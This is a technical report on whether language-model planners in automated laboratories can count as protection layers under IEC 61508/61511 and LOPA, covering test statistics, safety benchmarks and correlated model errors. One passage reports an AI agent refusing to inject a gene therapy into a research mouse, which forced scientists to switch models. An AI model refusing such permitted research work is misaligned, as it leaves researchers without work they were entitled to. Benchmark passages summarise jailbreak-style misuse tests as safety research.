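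The drafts are not entirely consistent. In BSI's text of Part 3, which deals with software, the scope covers class I and then mentions classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb, so it is unclear whether it covers them. Engineers should use Part 3 only with Part 1, so the wording of Part 1 is the safer guide. Under that wording, a general-purpose planner in class III could not obtain a safety integrity level (SIL) through the new edition. The computer running it could still obtain one, because the draft allows SILs for hardware whatever class of software it runs. A supplier might therefore offer a SIL 2 computer with a language model installed, but the rating would not cover the model's decisions.

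The draft of IEC 61508 exempts a system with a risk reduction factor below 10, the lower limit of SIL 1, only if that system can achieve a tolerable risk on its own. A planner that serves as one of several layers does not meet that condition, so the standard covers it even if its factor is below 10.

| Document | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511-1 | Rules for process plants, including the limit of 10 | In use, 2016 edition with 2017 amendment |
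| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on classes and usage levels | Published in 2024 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | General rules for electronic safety systems | Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Additional requirements for AI | Still a draft in June 2026 |

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to completion. IEC (2025) circulated an earlier draft of Part 1 for a vote that closed in May 2025, and IEC's catalogue entry (2026) shows that the latest vote has closed. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

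TS 22440 appears to be further behind. The German standards body's project entry (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*) says Part 1 sets requirements to be used alongside existing safety standards. These will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI systems, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, a set of worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the specification as a draft in June. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, its rules for class II software will depend on an unfinished document.

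### Zero credit or a factor of ten

These gaps are the main argument for giving a planner no credit. If no known method can verify a class III model, an analyst has no basis for assigning it a PFD of 0.1. The figure would be a guess, and relying on it would mean leaving a safety device off the heated vessel. Refusing credit also has little downside when a simple device such as a cut-out can provide the protection, and the planner can still switch off the power as an extra precaution.

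Supporters of limited credit can reply that LOPA already allows credit for safeguards that nobody can fully verify. Analysts can credit a trained technician's response to an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of 10, although no engineer can inspect the technician's reasoning. They can give an ordinary controller the same credit without requiring it to meet the standard for safety systems, and the limit of 10 keeps the claim modest. Giving a planner no credit may even add risk, because companies have to document and test the functions they credit, whereas an uncredited planner may go untested while staff gradually come to rely on it.

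Another argument for a factor of up to 10 is that it may be possible to measure how safely a model behaves. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measures of how AI agents behave over a whole task, including the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation and whether someone can interrupt it. The paper suggests that these figures could serve as quantitative evidence in a functional safety analysis. Lighter rules at this level also have some support. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, reports that some people would not regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 too strongly. Kindermann adds that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use an AI that would have prevented an accident.

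But Kindermann also complains that people put some data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. Kindermann would rather ask how they manage the system's requirements and configuration, and what solid proof they have that the concept is valid. The proposed measures, the rate of unsafe actions and the ability to interrupt an agent, would not provide that proof for a protection layer. The rate of unsafe actions shows how often an agent creates a hazard, so in a LOPA it helps to estimate the frequency of initiating events. The ability to interrupt an agent is useful to whatever safeguard stops it. A PFD for the planner would have to come from tests of how often it fails to cut the power when the thermostat sticks.

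At the end of 2026, giving no credit is more defensible for a general-purpose planner, and for accidents that could injure someone. A model can reasonably be compared with a technician, but a technician's credit depends on training, a written procedure and enough time to act, and a laboratory would have to establish equivalents for the model. A risk reduction factor of up to 10 is easier to defend for a fixed model with one narrow task, its own sensor and switch, and a record of tests against the fault in question. The laboratory can limit the damage from a mistaken credit by repeating the calculation with the model's probability of failure on demand set to 1. It may accept the risk if only a batch of samples then lacks full protection, but it should install the cut-out if a person does.

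## What failure probability could be defended for a model?

Researchers have measured how often language models answer questions about laboratory safety wrongly. For the heated vessel, an analyst needs to know how often the planner fails to cut the power when the thermostat sticks, and nobody appears to have published that figure. A laboratory that wants to claim a PFD for its planner will therefore have to run its own tests, and claiming a smaller PFD requires many more tests.

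### Scores on laboratory-safety tests

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios about biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as Lab Manager reported. It includes results for 19 models, the newest from early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered up to 87 percent of the text-only questions correctly.

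The models did worse when they had to list the hazards in a laboratory described to them, with a best score of 68 percent. In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the danger of fire but left out burns from the hot containers and the health effects of the vapour.

Some of these scores depend on how much a model writes. GPT-4o-mini scored highest at listing hazards partly because it wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher.

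*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures as well as text. It defined 164 robot tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and recorded the scenes through cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. In the two highest risk tiers, the right response was to stop and alert a person or to refuse the task. GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk in 32.9 percent of these cases, Google's Gemini-3-Pro in 22.9 percent, and people trained in the field in 5.5 percent. The models tended to overlook transparent glassware, much as the AEGIS camera system missed doses of water.

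Other tests concern deliberate misuse. *SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with 3,000 requests for dangerous or forbidden help in six scientific fields, such as instructions for making explosives. The share of answers that broke a written safety policy was lowest, at 10.6 percent, for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with step-by-step "thinking" switched on. It was 20.4 percent for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and highest, at 87.8 percent, for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1. SciRisk-Bench, a test from June 2026, covers ten kinds of risk. According to gentic.news, laboratory safety was among the three on which attempts to draw out unsafe answers succeeded most often.

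*Labference* (2026) tests a task closer to a planner's daily work, in which a simulated robot reads a balance, works out which standard weight is missing and puts it on the pan. A GPT-driven system chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed the task in only eight, partly because it dropped weights.

| Test | Date | Models | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 2024, later updated | Up to early 2025 | Hazards found in written scenarios | 68% at best |
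| Jiang and colleagues | 2026 | Up to August 2025 | Forbidden requests answered | 10.6% at best |
| Sun and colleagues | March 2026 | Including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro | Serious risks underestimated | 32.9% and 22.9% |
| *Labference* | November 2026 | A GPT-driven system | Weighing tasks completed | 8 of 10 |

The planners on RoboChem-Flex (GPT-5.5) and in LabApprentice (Claude Opus 5.5) are newer than the models in the first three rows and may score much better. The fourth test is recent but included only ten trials.

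### Why these scores are not PFDs

A PFD concerns real demands, and LABSHIELD did not draw its test cases from real demands, so its result is not a PFD. Treating it as one would give GPT-5.2 a PFD of 0.33, or a risk reduction factor of 3, and the trained people a factor of 18.

Zhou and colleagues wrote at least one question for every key point in their textbooks and official guidance, so a hazard that occurs once in a career can count as much as one that occurs every week. Sun and colleagues chose their tasks to balance the risk tiers, whereas most laboratory work is probably low-risk. Jiang and colleagues tested their requests on three small models and kept those that could draw a harmful answer. This filtering is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it makes failures more common than in ordinary use.

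A model's score can change greatly with the choice of test cases. GPT-4.1 broke the policy in 50.3 percent of cases on SOSBENCH, but Jiang and colleagues note that its rate can be as low as zero on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests that need little scientific knowledge. A larger sample would not remove this problem. With 3,000 requests, the margin of error on GPT-5's rate is only about one percentage point, but the rate measures answers to forbidden requests, so it does not cover faults such as a stuck thermostat, which involve no request.

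An invented example shows how much the mix of faults matters. Suppose that in nine out of ten real overheating faults the planner receives a plain high reading, which it misses 1 percent of the time. In the tenth, the thermometer has slipped out of the liquid and the reading barely moves, and the planner misses half of these faults. Its PFD is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

A test with equal numbers of the two faults would give a failure probability of 0.255, and a test with only plain readings would give 0.01. The same planner would seem to deserve no credit on the first test and credit for a factor of 100 on the second.

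A wrong answer may also be harmless. When GPT-4o left out burns from hot containers, a student who relied on the list could have been injured, but not if a robot had handled the containers behind a closed door. In other cases a model's error stops the work. According to ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר* (2026), the American company Exin Therapeutics wanted an AI agent to inject a gene therapy into the brain of a mouse with epilepsy. The first Anthropic model it chose refused because of the possible harm to the animal, and the scientists had to find another model. That refusal would count as a failure in a benchmark of useful work but not in a PFD, which includes only failures to protect.

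A model that answers questions well does not necessarily act well either. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered 73.2 percent of the LABSHIELD multiple-choice questions correctly. On the open questions, where the models had to find the hazards and plan the work themselves, GPT-4o's overall safety score was 41.7 out of 100 and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 51.2. A judging model gave GPT-4o's plans 78.4 points for feasibility under the safety rules, but only 32.9 percent of them matched the experts' plans.

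Benchmarks can also leave out the time a model takes to decide. The Labference simulator pauses the physical process while the model computes its next action. A real vessel would keep heating, so a planner could choose the right action too late to stop the vessel from bursting.

### Incident reports lack a denominator

Reports of real errors avoid some of these problems, but they rarely include the number of times nothing went wrong. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes an AI chemistry agent that made a small error while investigating whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts, then kept going. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer. The case shows that such an error can occur in drug research, but an analyst cannot tell from one case whether it happens in one project out of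 10 or one out of 10,000.

Lists of possible failures have the same limitation. *Safe-SDL* names several ways in which a fault can spread through an automated laboratory. In a "sensing-to-cognition cascade", for example, a failed sensor gives the model false information about the equipment. The list helps an analyst decide which scenarios to examine, but it doesn't include their frequencies. The paper uses LabSafety Bench as evidence of model errors.

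Even good accident statistics would not be enough to calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Zhou and colleagues cite US Chemical Safety Board records of 227 serious injuries and 57 deaths from accidental releases between April 2020 and July 2024. An analyst would also need to know how often safeguards had to act and succeeded.

### How many tests without a failure?

A laboratory can create its own demands, for example by feeding the planner a record of an overheating vessel and checking whether the power goes off in time. Even if the planner passes every test, the laboratory cannot claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of zero, because a planner that fails occasionally could also pass every test by chance.

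Suppose the planner fails on a share *p* of demands. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the largest *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean record, and so solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The result is the 95 percent upper bound on the PFD:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

After 29 clean tests the upper bound is 0.098, which supports a PFD of 0.1. After 28 it is still slightly above 0.1. An analyst can quickly estimate the bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean tests.

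If the model fails during testing, supporting the same claim takes more tests. With one failure, the analyst has to consider the chance of either no failures or exactly one, and needs about 60 percent more tests than with none.

| PFD to support | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure | Tests with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

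If the planner fails one of its 29 tests, the upper bound on its failure probability rises from 0.098 to 0.153, and the risk reduction factor that the laboratory can support falls from 10 to about 6.5. By the same method, the ten correct choices in Labference show only that the error rate in choosing a weight is probably below 26 percent. With eight of ten tasks completed, the upper bound on the rate of failed tasks is 51 percent.

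The laboratory must decide on the number of tests in advance. If it wants to allow for one failure, it should plan 46 tests from the start. It should not plan 29 tests, add 17 more if one fails, and then use the figure for 46. A planner with a true PFD of exactly 0.1 would pass this two-stage test about 7 percent of the time, so the result would no longer have 95 percent confidence.

A planner also needs to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If it misses one fault in 20, its PFD is 0.05, half the target of 0.1, but it will pass 29 tests in a row only 23 percent of the time. If it misses one in 100, it will pass them all about 75 percent of the time.

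If a laboratory waited for real faults, a thermostat that sticks once in ten years would take 290 years to produce 29 demands. One deliberate test a month would produce them in about two and a half years, but demonstrating a PFD of 0.01 would take 25 years at that rate. A laboratory could replay 29 recorded or simulated faults in a day.

### Hardware and the cost of rare errors

The planner's sensor, network and power switch can fail too. With the hardware PFD of 0.05 used earlier, the model can miss at most about one fault in 19. Showing that takes 56 tests without a miss, instead of the 29 needed if the hardware never failed.

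Testing the complete chain 29 times in one day can reveal how the model decides, but it shows only that the switch works on that day, and the switch may stick three months later. The laboratory therefore needs many different tests of the model and regular tests of the hardware throughout the year.

The same statistics apply when the planner is the cause of an accident. If a laboratory had someone check every plan for a year and found none that would overheat the vessel, dividing 3 by one year would give an upper bound of 3 hazardous plans per year, however many plans the planner wrote. To show that the planner starts the scenario no more often than an ordinary control loop fails (0.1 times per year), the laboratory would need 30 years without a hazardous plan, or about 150,000 plans at 5,000 per year.

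A laboratory could generate the plans faster than it uses them, but someone would still have to judge each plan, and the requests would have to resemble real requests. Most laboratories will find it easier to assume that the planner writes a few hazardous plans per year and to install safeguards that can handle them.

### When tests are not independent

The formula treats every test as a new trial. Running the same overheating record 29 times does not provide 29 trials, because a model tends to respond to the same input in the same way. If it recognises the fault once, it will probably do so every time, and the result is little evidence of how it would respond to a different record.

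Suppose a laboratory writes 30 situations and runs each ten times without a failure. Counting all 300 runs gives an upper bound on the failure probability of just under 0.01. If the ten runs of a situation always agree, the laboratory has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 0.095. The correct bound probably lies between these, but the analyst cannot work out where from a record without failures, so it is safer to count situations. Repeated runs still help find situations that the planner handles correctly only some of the time.

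Steps within one experiment depend on each other too. In Mukherjee's case, the danger was that later steps would build on the first error. A planner that misreads the volume of a vessel may then choose the wrong heating rate and the wrong alarm limit, and an analyst should count these errors together as one failed experiment. An experiment with 20 correct steps likewise counts as one success. Labference also keeps all decisions from one run together in its statistics.

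Even if the tests are independent of one another, the planner may not be independent of other safeguards. A second model that tends to make the same errors could also pass 29 tests and then fail on the same fault as the first.

### Which faults belong in the test

A laboratory should draw its test situations from the faults that could occur on its equipment, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. For the heated vessel, it could start with the maintenance records of its thermostats and the temperature logs of past experiments, then vary the solvent, the fill level, the stage of the experiment and how fast the temperature rises. Some tests should include a second problem, such as a late reading or a confusing error message, because faults often occur together.

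If one overheating fault in 100 involves a slipped thermometer, a set of 29 representative tests will probably contain none. The planner could miss that fault every time and still pass. LOPA partly addresses this because each scenario has its own calculation. An analyst who considers the slipped thermometer dangerous can make it a separate scenario with its own 29 tests. But 12 scenarios would require 348 tests, and successes in one scenario cannot make up for a failure in another.

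This also prevents the laboratory from using easy cases to reach a high overall score. A planner may correctly stop 1,000 runs because a bottle is empty, but those successes do not support a PFD for responding to an overheating vessel.

The tests must also include normal situations. A planner that cuts the power at every reading would never miss an overheating vessel, but it would be useless. Labference uses pairs of cases that have the same goal but differ in one fact that changes the correct choice. A laboratory could do the same with two almost identical records, one in which the temperature settles at 60 °C and one in which it keeps rising. False stops do not count towards the PFD, but Bridges and colleagues warn that unnecessary shutdowns waste money and increase the risk of an accident during the restart.

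A test should look like normal operation to the planner. If the prompt mentions a drill, or every test begins with the same unusual message, the planner may respond to that clue and behave differently during a real fault.

### What to retest after a change

Each result applies only to the system that was tested. Labference defines the system it tests by the model's revision, its memory, its tools, the observations it receives and the software that turns its output into actions. For a laboratory planner, the definition should also include the prompt's instructions and the thinking settings.

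Small changes in a model's settings can have large effects on its failure rate. When Jiang and colleagues switched on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its rate of policy violations fell from 42.7 to 14.1 percent. More thinking did not reduce it further. The rate was 12.5 percent with a thinking budget of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 16.7 percent with about 16,000. This was partly because the scoring counted the visible reasoning as part of the answer. A planner's hidden reasoning would not operate laboratory equipment, but the result is still a good reason to record the thinking setting and keep it fixed.

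The second column of this table gives evidence from the benchmarks, and the third gives an inference for a laboratory that credits its planner as a protection layer.

| Change | Evidence that it can matter | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or revision | In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Claude 4.1 Opus with thinking broke the policy more often than the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet (14.5% against 10.6%) | All tests of the planner's decisions |
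| Safety rules in the prompt | GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did much worse on safety when Sun and colleagues removed the rules | All tests of the planner's decisions |
| Access to reference documents | Most models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored lower when software added retrieved text to the question | All tests of the planner's decisions, with the documents available |
| Camera | Sharper images helped models recognise hazard symbols and glassware, as Sun and colleagues found | Every scenario that relies on the camera |
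| Identical replacement for the power switch | None needed, as the model is unchanged | The hardware test |

Training a model further on a laboratory's own data also makes it a new model. Jiang and colleagues tested six models specialised in scientific fields and found that they broke the policy in 59 to 92 percent of cases. The researchers suspect that specialised training can weaken earlier safety training.

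The count of clean tests returns to zero when the model changes. If the old revision passed 29 tests and the new one has passed ten, only those ten count for the new revision, and they support an upper bound of 0.26 on its PFD. Until the laboratory finishes the new tests, it should either keep the old revision in service or set the planner's PFD to 1.

A laboratory can reasonably use the old model's results to decide whether an update is worth testing, but they are weak evidence for the updated model's PFD. Newer models are usually more capable, but not necessarily at every task. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini-2.0-Flash was worse than the earlier Gemini-1.5-Flash at predicting the consequences of unsafe actions. These are old models, and some other reversals in the same study disappeared once every model had to give answers of the same length. Still, a laboratory cannot know in advance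 whether its own update will make the planner worse at the task that matters for the vessel.

Repeating the old tests is a quick first check that the update hasn't broken anything, but the tests that support the PFD should use new situations. If the planner fails a test, a technician will probably edit the prompt until it passes, which may not improve how the planner handles other faults. The laboratory can avoid this by keeping one set of situations for improving the planner and a second set that nobody uses until the final test.

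A planner updated four times a year would therefore need 116 clean tests per scenario each year to keep a PFD of 0.1, and 1,196 to keep one of 0.01. A fixed model on the laboratory's own computer needs new tests only when the laboratory decides to change it.

### Values from the site's own records

Bridges and colleagues insist that every value in a LOPA must be defensible. They complain that analysts pick PFDs from a published list without checking that their own safeguards perform that well. Local conditions can make a large difference. For example, a relief valve is much more reliable in clean gas than in acid. A planner's performance will likewise depend on the sensors, procedures and experiments at its site, so a supplier's figure from another laboratory is only a starting point.

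A site that wants to use a lower PFD than other people's data support must justify it statistically and in writing. Twenty years of operation may not be enough. By the calculation above, a control loop with no failures in that time still has an upper bound of 0.15 failures per year, which is too high to establish the typical value of 0.1. No planner has a record that long, and there is no accepted list of values for planners.

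Bridges and colleagues also describe how sites make their equipment look better than it is, either by leaving out failures of parts that belong to the layer or by not counting faults that staff found and corrected before they caused trouble. On the heated vessel, if the planner fails to react and a passing technician switches off the heater, the planner has still failed on that demand. If the network is down, the layer has failed even though the model made no mistake.

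Human safeguards need the same evidence. According to Bridges and colleagues, a company must validate and document a person's response to an alarm before counting it as a layer, yet most companies they deal with have no programme for testing such responses. A laboratory that has run 29 realistic and varied drills on a fixed planner may therefore have better evidence for that planner than many plants have for their operators. This comparison strengthens the case for a factor of 10 for a narrow, fixed model. It does not support a higher factor, because IEC 61511-1 would still limit the factor to 10 after 299 clean drills, and the extra drills would only give the laboratory more margin.

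The defensible PFD for a general-purpose planner remains 1 because a laboratory cannot show that its tests represent the situations the planner may encounter.

After the drills, the laboratory has to keep checking the failure probability against real operation. Bridges and colleagues count a near miss whenever a fault reaches the last one or two layers, or when someone finds a layer in a failed state. They estimate that companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident with losses, but industry actually reports about 2. An automated laboratory has an advantage because its software can record every demand on a layer. For example, if the over-temperature cut-out trips on the heated vessel, staff can check the log to see whether the planner had received the high reading and what it did.

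These records take precedence over the earlier tests. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a site that follows all the industry's advice on relief valves but finds certain valves damaged at every inspection. The site cannot keep using the usual PFD for those valves. Likewise, if a planner passes 29 drills and then misses two of its first three real faults, the laboratory should set the planner's PFD back to 1 and rely on the cut-out.

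## What would make a model independent of the other layers?

To count as an independent protection layer, a model must be able to stop an accident regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. A model that plans experiments fails this requirement if its own plan caused the problem, or if it shares a thermometer with the over-temperature cut-out.

For more protection, a laboratory might add a second language model as a reviewer that can also stop the experiment. If each model had a PFD of 0.1 and they failed independently, the pair would have a PFD of 0.01. Experiments on other tasks suggest that language models fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent.

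### What two layers in one control system may share

IEC 61511-1 requires only partial separation. Under clause 9.3.4, at most two functions in a scenario may run through the same ordinary control system. The analyst may credit two protection layers in that system, or only one if the system's failure starts the scenario. Each layer can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, so the limit for two is 100. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* gives the same total.

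In Kenexis's podcast, Marszal applies the clause to the industrial furnace. The controller regulates the flow of liquid, sounds an alarm when the tubes get too hot, and turns down the flame when the flow drops. If the flow control loop fails, the company may credit the alarm or the flame reduction, but not both. If the cause is a broken pump that is switched manually, outside the control system, the company may credit both.

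Clause 9.3.5 requires each credited layer to be separate enough from the cause and from the other layer to achieve the risk reduction claimed for it. The clause does not prescribe which parts to separate, but its notes list things to consider, including processors, input and output modules, relays, field devices, programs, networks, databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools. Marszal's rule of thumb allows two layers to share only the controller's processor. Bridges and colleagues want separate processor cards too, and allow the layers to share only the backplane, the board that the cards plug into.

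Marszal's analyses show that two layers with a common processor can still reach a combined factor of 100, but that such a system cannot reach 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the processor has a PFD of 0.005 and the rest of each layer has a PFD of 0.07. Two layers then fail together with a probability of about 0.005 + 0.07², or 0.0099, which gives a factor of about 100. A third layer on the same processor lowers the probability only to about 0.005 + 0.07³, or 0.0053. The factor rises only to about 190 because a layer that uses the processor cannot protect against its failure.

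A note to clause 9.3.5 also rules out the hot backup controller, a spare that takes over when the main controller fails. The two controllers share parts such as the backplane, the diagnostic software and the mechanism that switches between them, and the spare takes over only if something detects the failure. Marszal contrasts this with a safety controller, in which the duplicate units each do the full work continuously and compare their results.

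A laboratory that keeps a second copy of its planner on standby has a hot backup. The copy helps if the first server crashes, but not if the planner confidently reports that an overheating vessel is fine, because the switching software still registers the planner as working normally.

### What a planner and a reviewer can share

The notes to the clause were written for controllers, so applying them to language models is an inference. A planner and a reviewing model can share at least nine things.

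| Shared item | How both models could fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | Both overlook the same hazard | Use a different model as reviewer |
| Training data | Both learned the same wrong fact about a solvent | Check the fact against a measurement |
| Prompt | The instructions leave out a pressure limit | Have another person write the reviewer's instructions from the hazard analysis |
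| Retrieved documents | A data sheet contains an error | Give the reviewer a second source |
| Sensor readings | The thermometer has slipped out of the liquid | Install a second thermometer in another position |
| Inventory records | The database lists the wrong chemical in a bottle | Scan the label on the bottle |
| Network | An outage cuts both models off from the heater | Connect one of them by a separate line |
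| Credentials | One expired password locks both out | Use separate accounts |
| Supplier | An outage or update affects both | Run one model on the laboratory's own computer |

Separate accounts and a second thermometer are easy fixes that cost little. Shared training data is the hardest problem to fix, because competing companies train their models on much of the same public text, and a laboratory can't inspect or change that text.

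Separate parts can also fail for the same reason. Clause 9.4 therefore calls for an assessment of the layers' diversity and physical separation as well as their independence. Marszal gives the example of two flow sensors connected separately to the same pipe, where dirty liquid can plug both. A single bypass switch that disables several devices is another shared cause of failure. In an automated laboratory, a maintenance mode that disables both the planner and the reviewer would have the same effect.

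Bridges and colleagues apply a simple rule to people. An analyst may count a work group, such as one operating shift, only once in a scenario, even if a different member of the group responds the second time. Two sessions of the same language model have more in common than two operators on a shift, so it would be odd to treat them more generously. (A human approver who relies on the planner's own summary has a similar problem.)

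Marszal's rule can accept two layers with a common processor, but that reasoning does not extend to two sessions of one model. The calculation above works only because a processor rarely breaks, which makes its PFD very small. A language model makes mistakes far more often. If the common part had a PFD of 0.05, the pair could never reduce risk by a factor of more than 20, however good the rest of the equipment was.

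### How often different models make the same mistake

The experiments that follow measure how often language models fail on the same tasks when they answer questions, judge statements or write programs. None of the experiments involved a laboratory accident.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Comparing two models' answers will therefore miss many of the errors they make together. The 60 percent figure is not the share of failures that two models have in common, because it leaves out the questions that only one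 of them got wrong.

Agreement is also weak evidence in larger groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. By a standard formula, this correlation makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones.

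People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. But at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. A laboratory could use this by letting any one model stop the heater. This would cause more false stops, since each model would add its own.

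Under that arrangement, the layer fails only when every model misses the fault. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. If the 330 problems had been faults on a vessel, a layer of 67 models would have had a PFD of 0.052 and a risk reduction factor of 19. On graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, all models failed 12.7 percent of the time.

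Chen also shows that measuring models in pairs is not enough to predict how often they all fail together. A calculation from all the pairwise correlations predicted that the 67 models would all fail on 2.3 percent of the mathematics problems, less than half the true rate. Groups of three or more models can have the same pairwise correlations but different rates of total failure. A laboratory with three models therefore has to measure how often all three miss the same fault.

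Different models can make the same error because some tasks make a particular mistake likely. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written by people working separately often failed on the same inputs. This time AI agents wrote the programs, and 48 passed an entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs from different agents in which both programs had faults, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs had to find the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many computed the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Other common failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Two models that read the same unclear safety rule could likewise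 misunderstand it in the same way.

Using different models helps. Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30 percent. The choice of models mattered much more than the prompting strategy, so a laboratory should not expect much independence from giving the same model a second prompt that tells it to be critical.

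A model from a different supplier may still make many of the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers trained to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so a laboratory has to test the pair it intends to use.

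### What shared failures do to the calculation

Suppose a pump slowly feeds a reagent into a reaction that gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. The cooling pump, which has a manual switch, fails 0.1 times per year. A relief valve behind a shut-off valve has a PFD of 0.1. The tolerable frequency of a severe injury is still 0.0001 per year, so the remaining safeguards need a combined PFD of 0.01.

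The laboratory proposes two language models as checkers. Each has its own thermometer, its own way to stop the feed, and a PFD of 0.1. If they fail independently, their combined PFD is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which just meets the vessel's target.

Now suppose that a share *β* of each checker's failures has a cause that defeats the other one too. The checkers fail together either when such a cause occurs or when both happen to fail separately:

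**joint PFD ≈ β × PFD + ((1 − β) × PFD)²**

With 30 percent of failures shared, the result is 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)², or 0.0349. The first term accounts for 0.03 of that.

| Shared failures | Joint PFD | Risk reduction factor | Injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.035 | 29 | 0.00035 |
| 60% | 0.062 | 16 | 0.00062 |
| All | 0.1 | 10 | 0.001 |

At 30 percent the injury frequency is three and a half times the target, and at 60 percent it is six times. The second checker still lowers the frequency in both cases, but by much less than the factor of 10 an analyst would get by multiplying.

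Nobody has measured *β* for checkers in a laboratory, so 30 and 60 percent are assumptions. Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula that uses the correlation *ρ* between two models' errors. When both models have the same failure probability *p*, it becomes

**joint failure probability = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

With *p* at 0.1, their correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 give joint probabilities of 0.033 and 0.042, and Kohli's correlation of 0.39 gives 0.045. They come from very different tasks, but they suggest that 30 percent is not a pessimistic assumption.

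Making each checker more reliable may reduce joint failures more than making the checkers less similar. If each checker has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 and 30 percent of failures are shared, the joint PFD is 0.035. Halving each checker's PFD lowers the joint PFD to 0.016, while halving the shared portion lowers it only to 0.022. This fits the finding of Gorbett and colleagues that a lower correlation did little to reduce joint errors.

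The laboratory can also avoid estimating *β* by testing the two checkers as one layer, showing both the same faults and counting a failure only when both miss the same fault. By the calculation for a single planner, 299 varied and representative situations without a joint miss would support a joint PFD of 0.01. Testing each checker 29 times on different faults would not support that figure, because the tests would not show whether both checkers miss the same faults.

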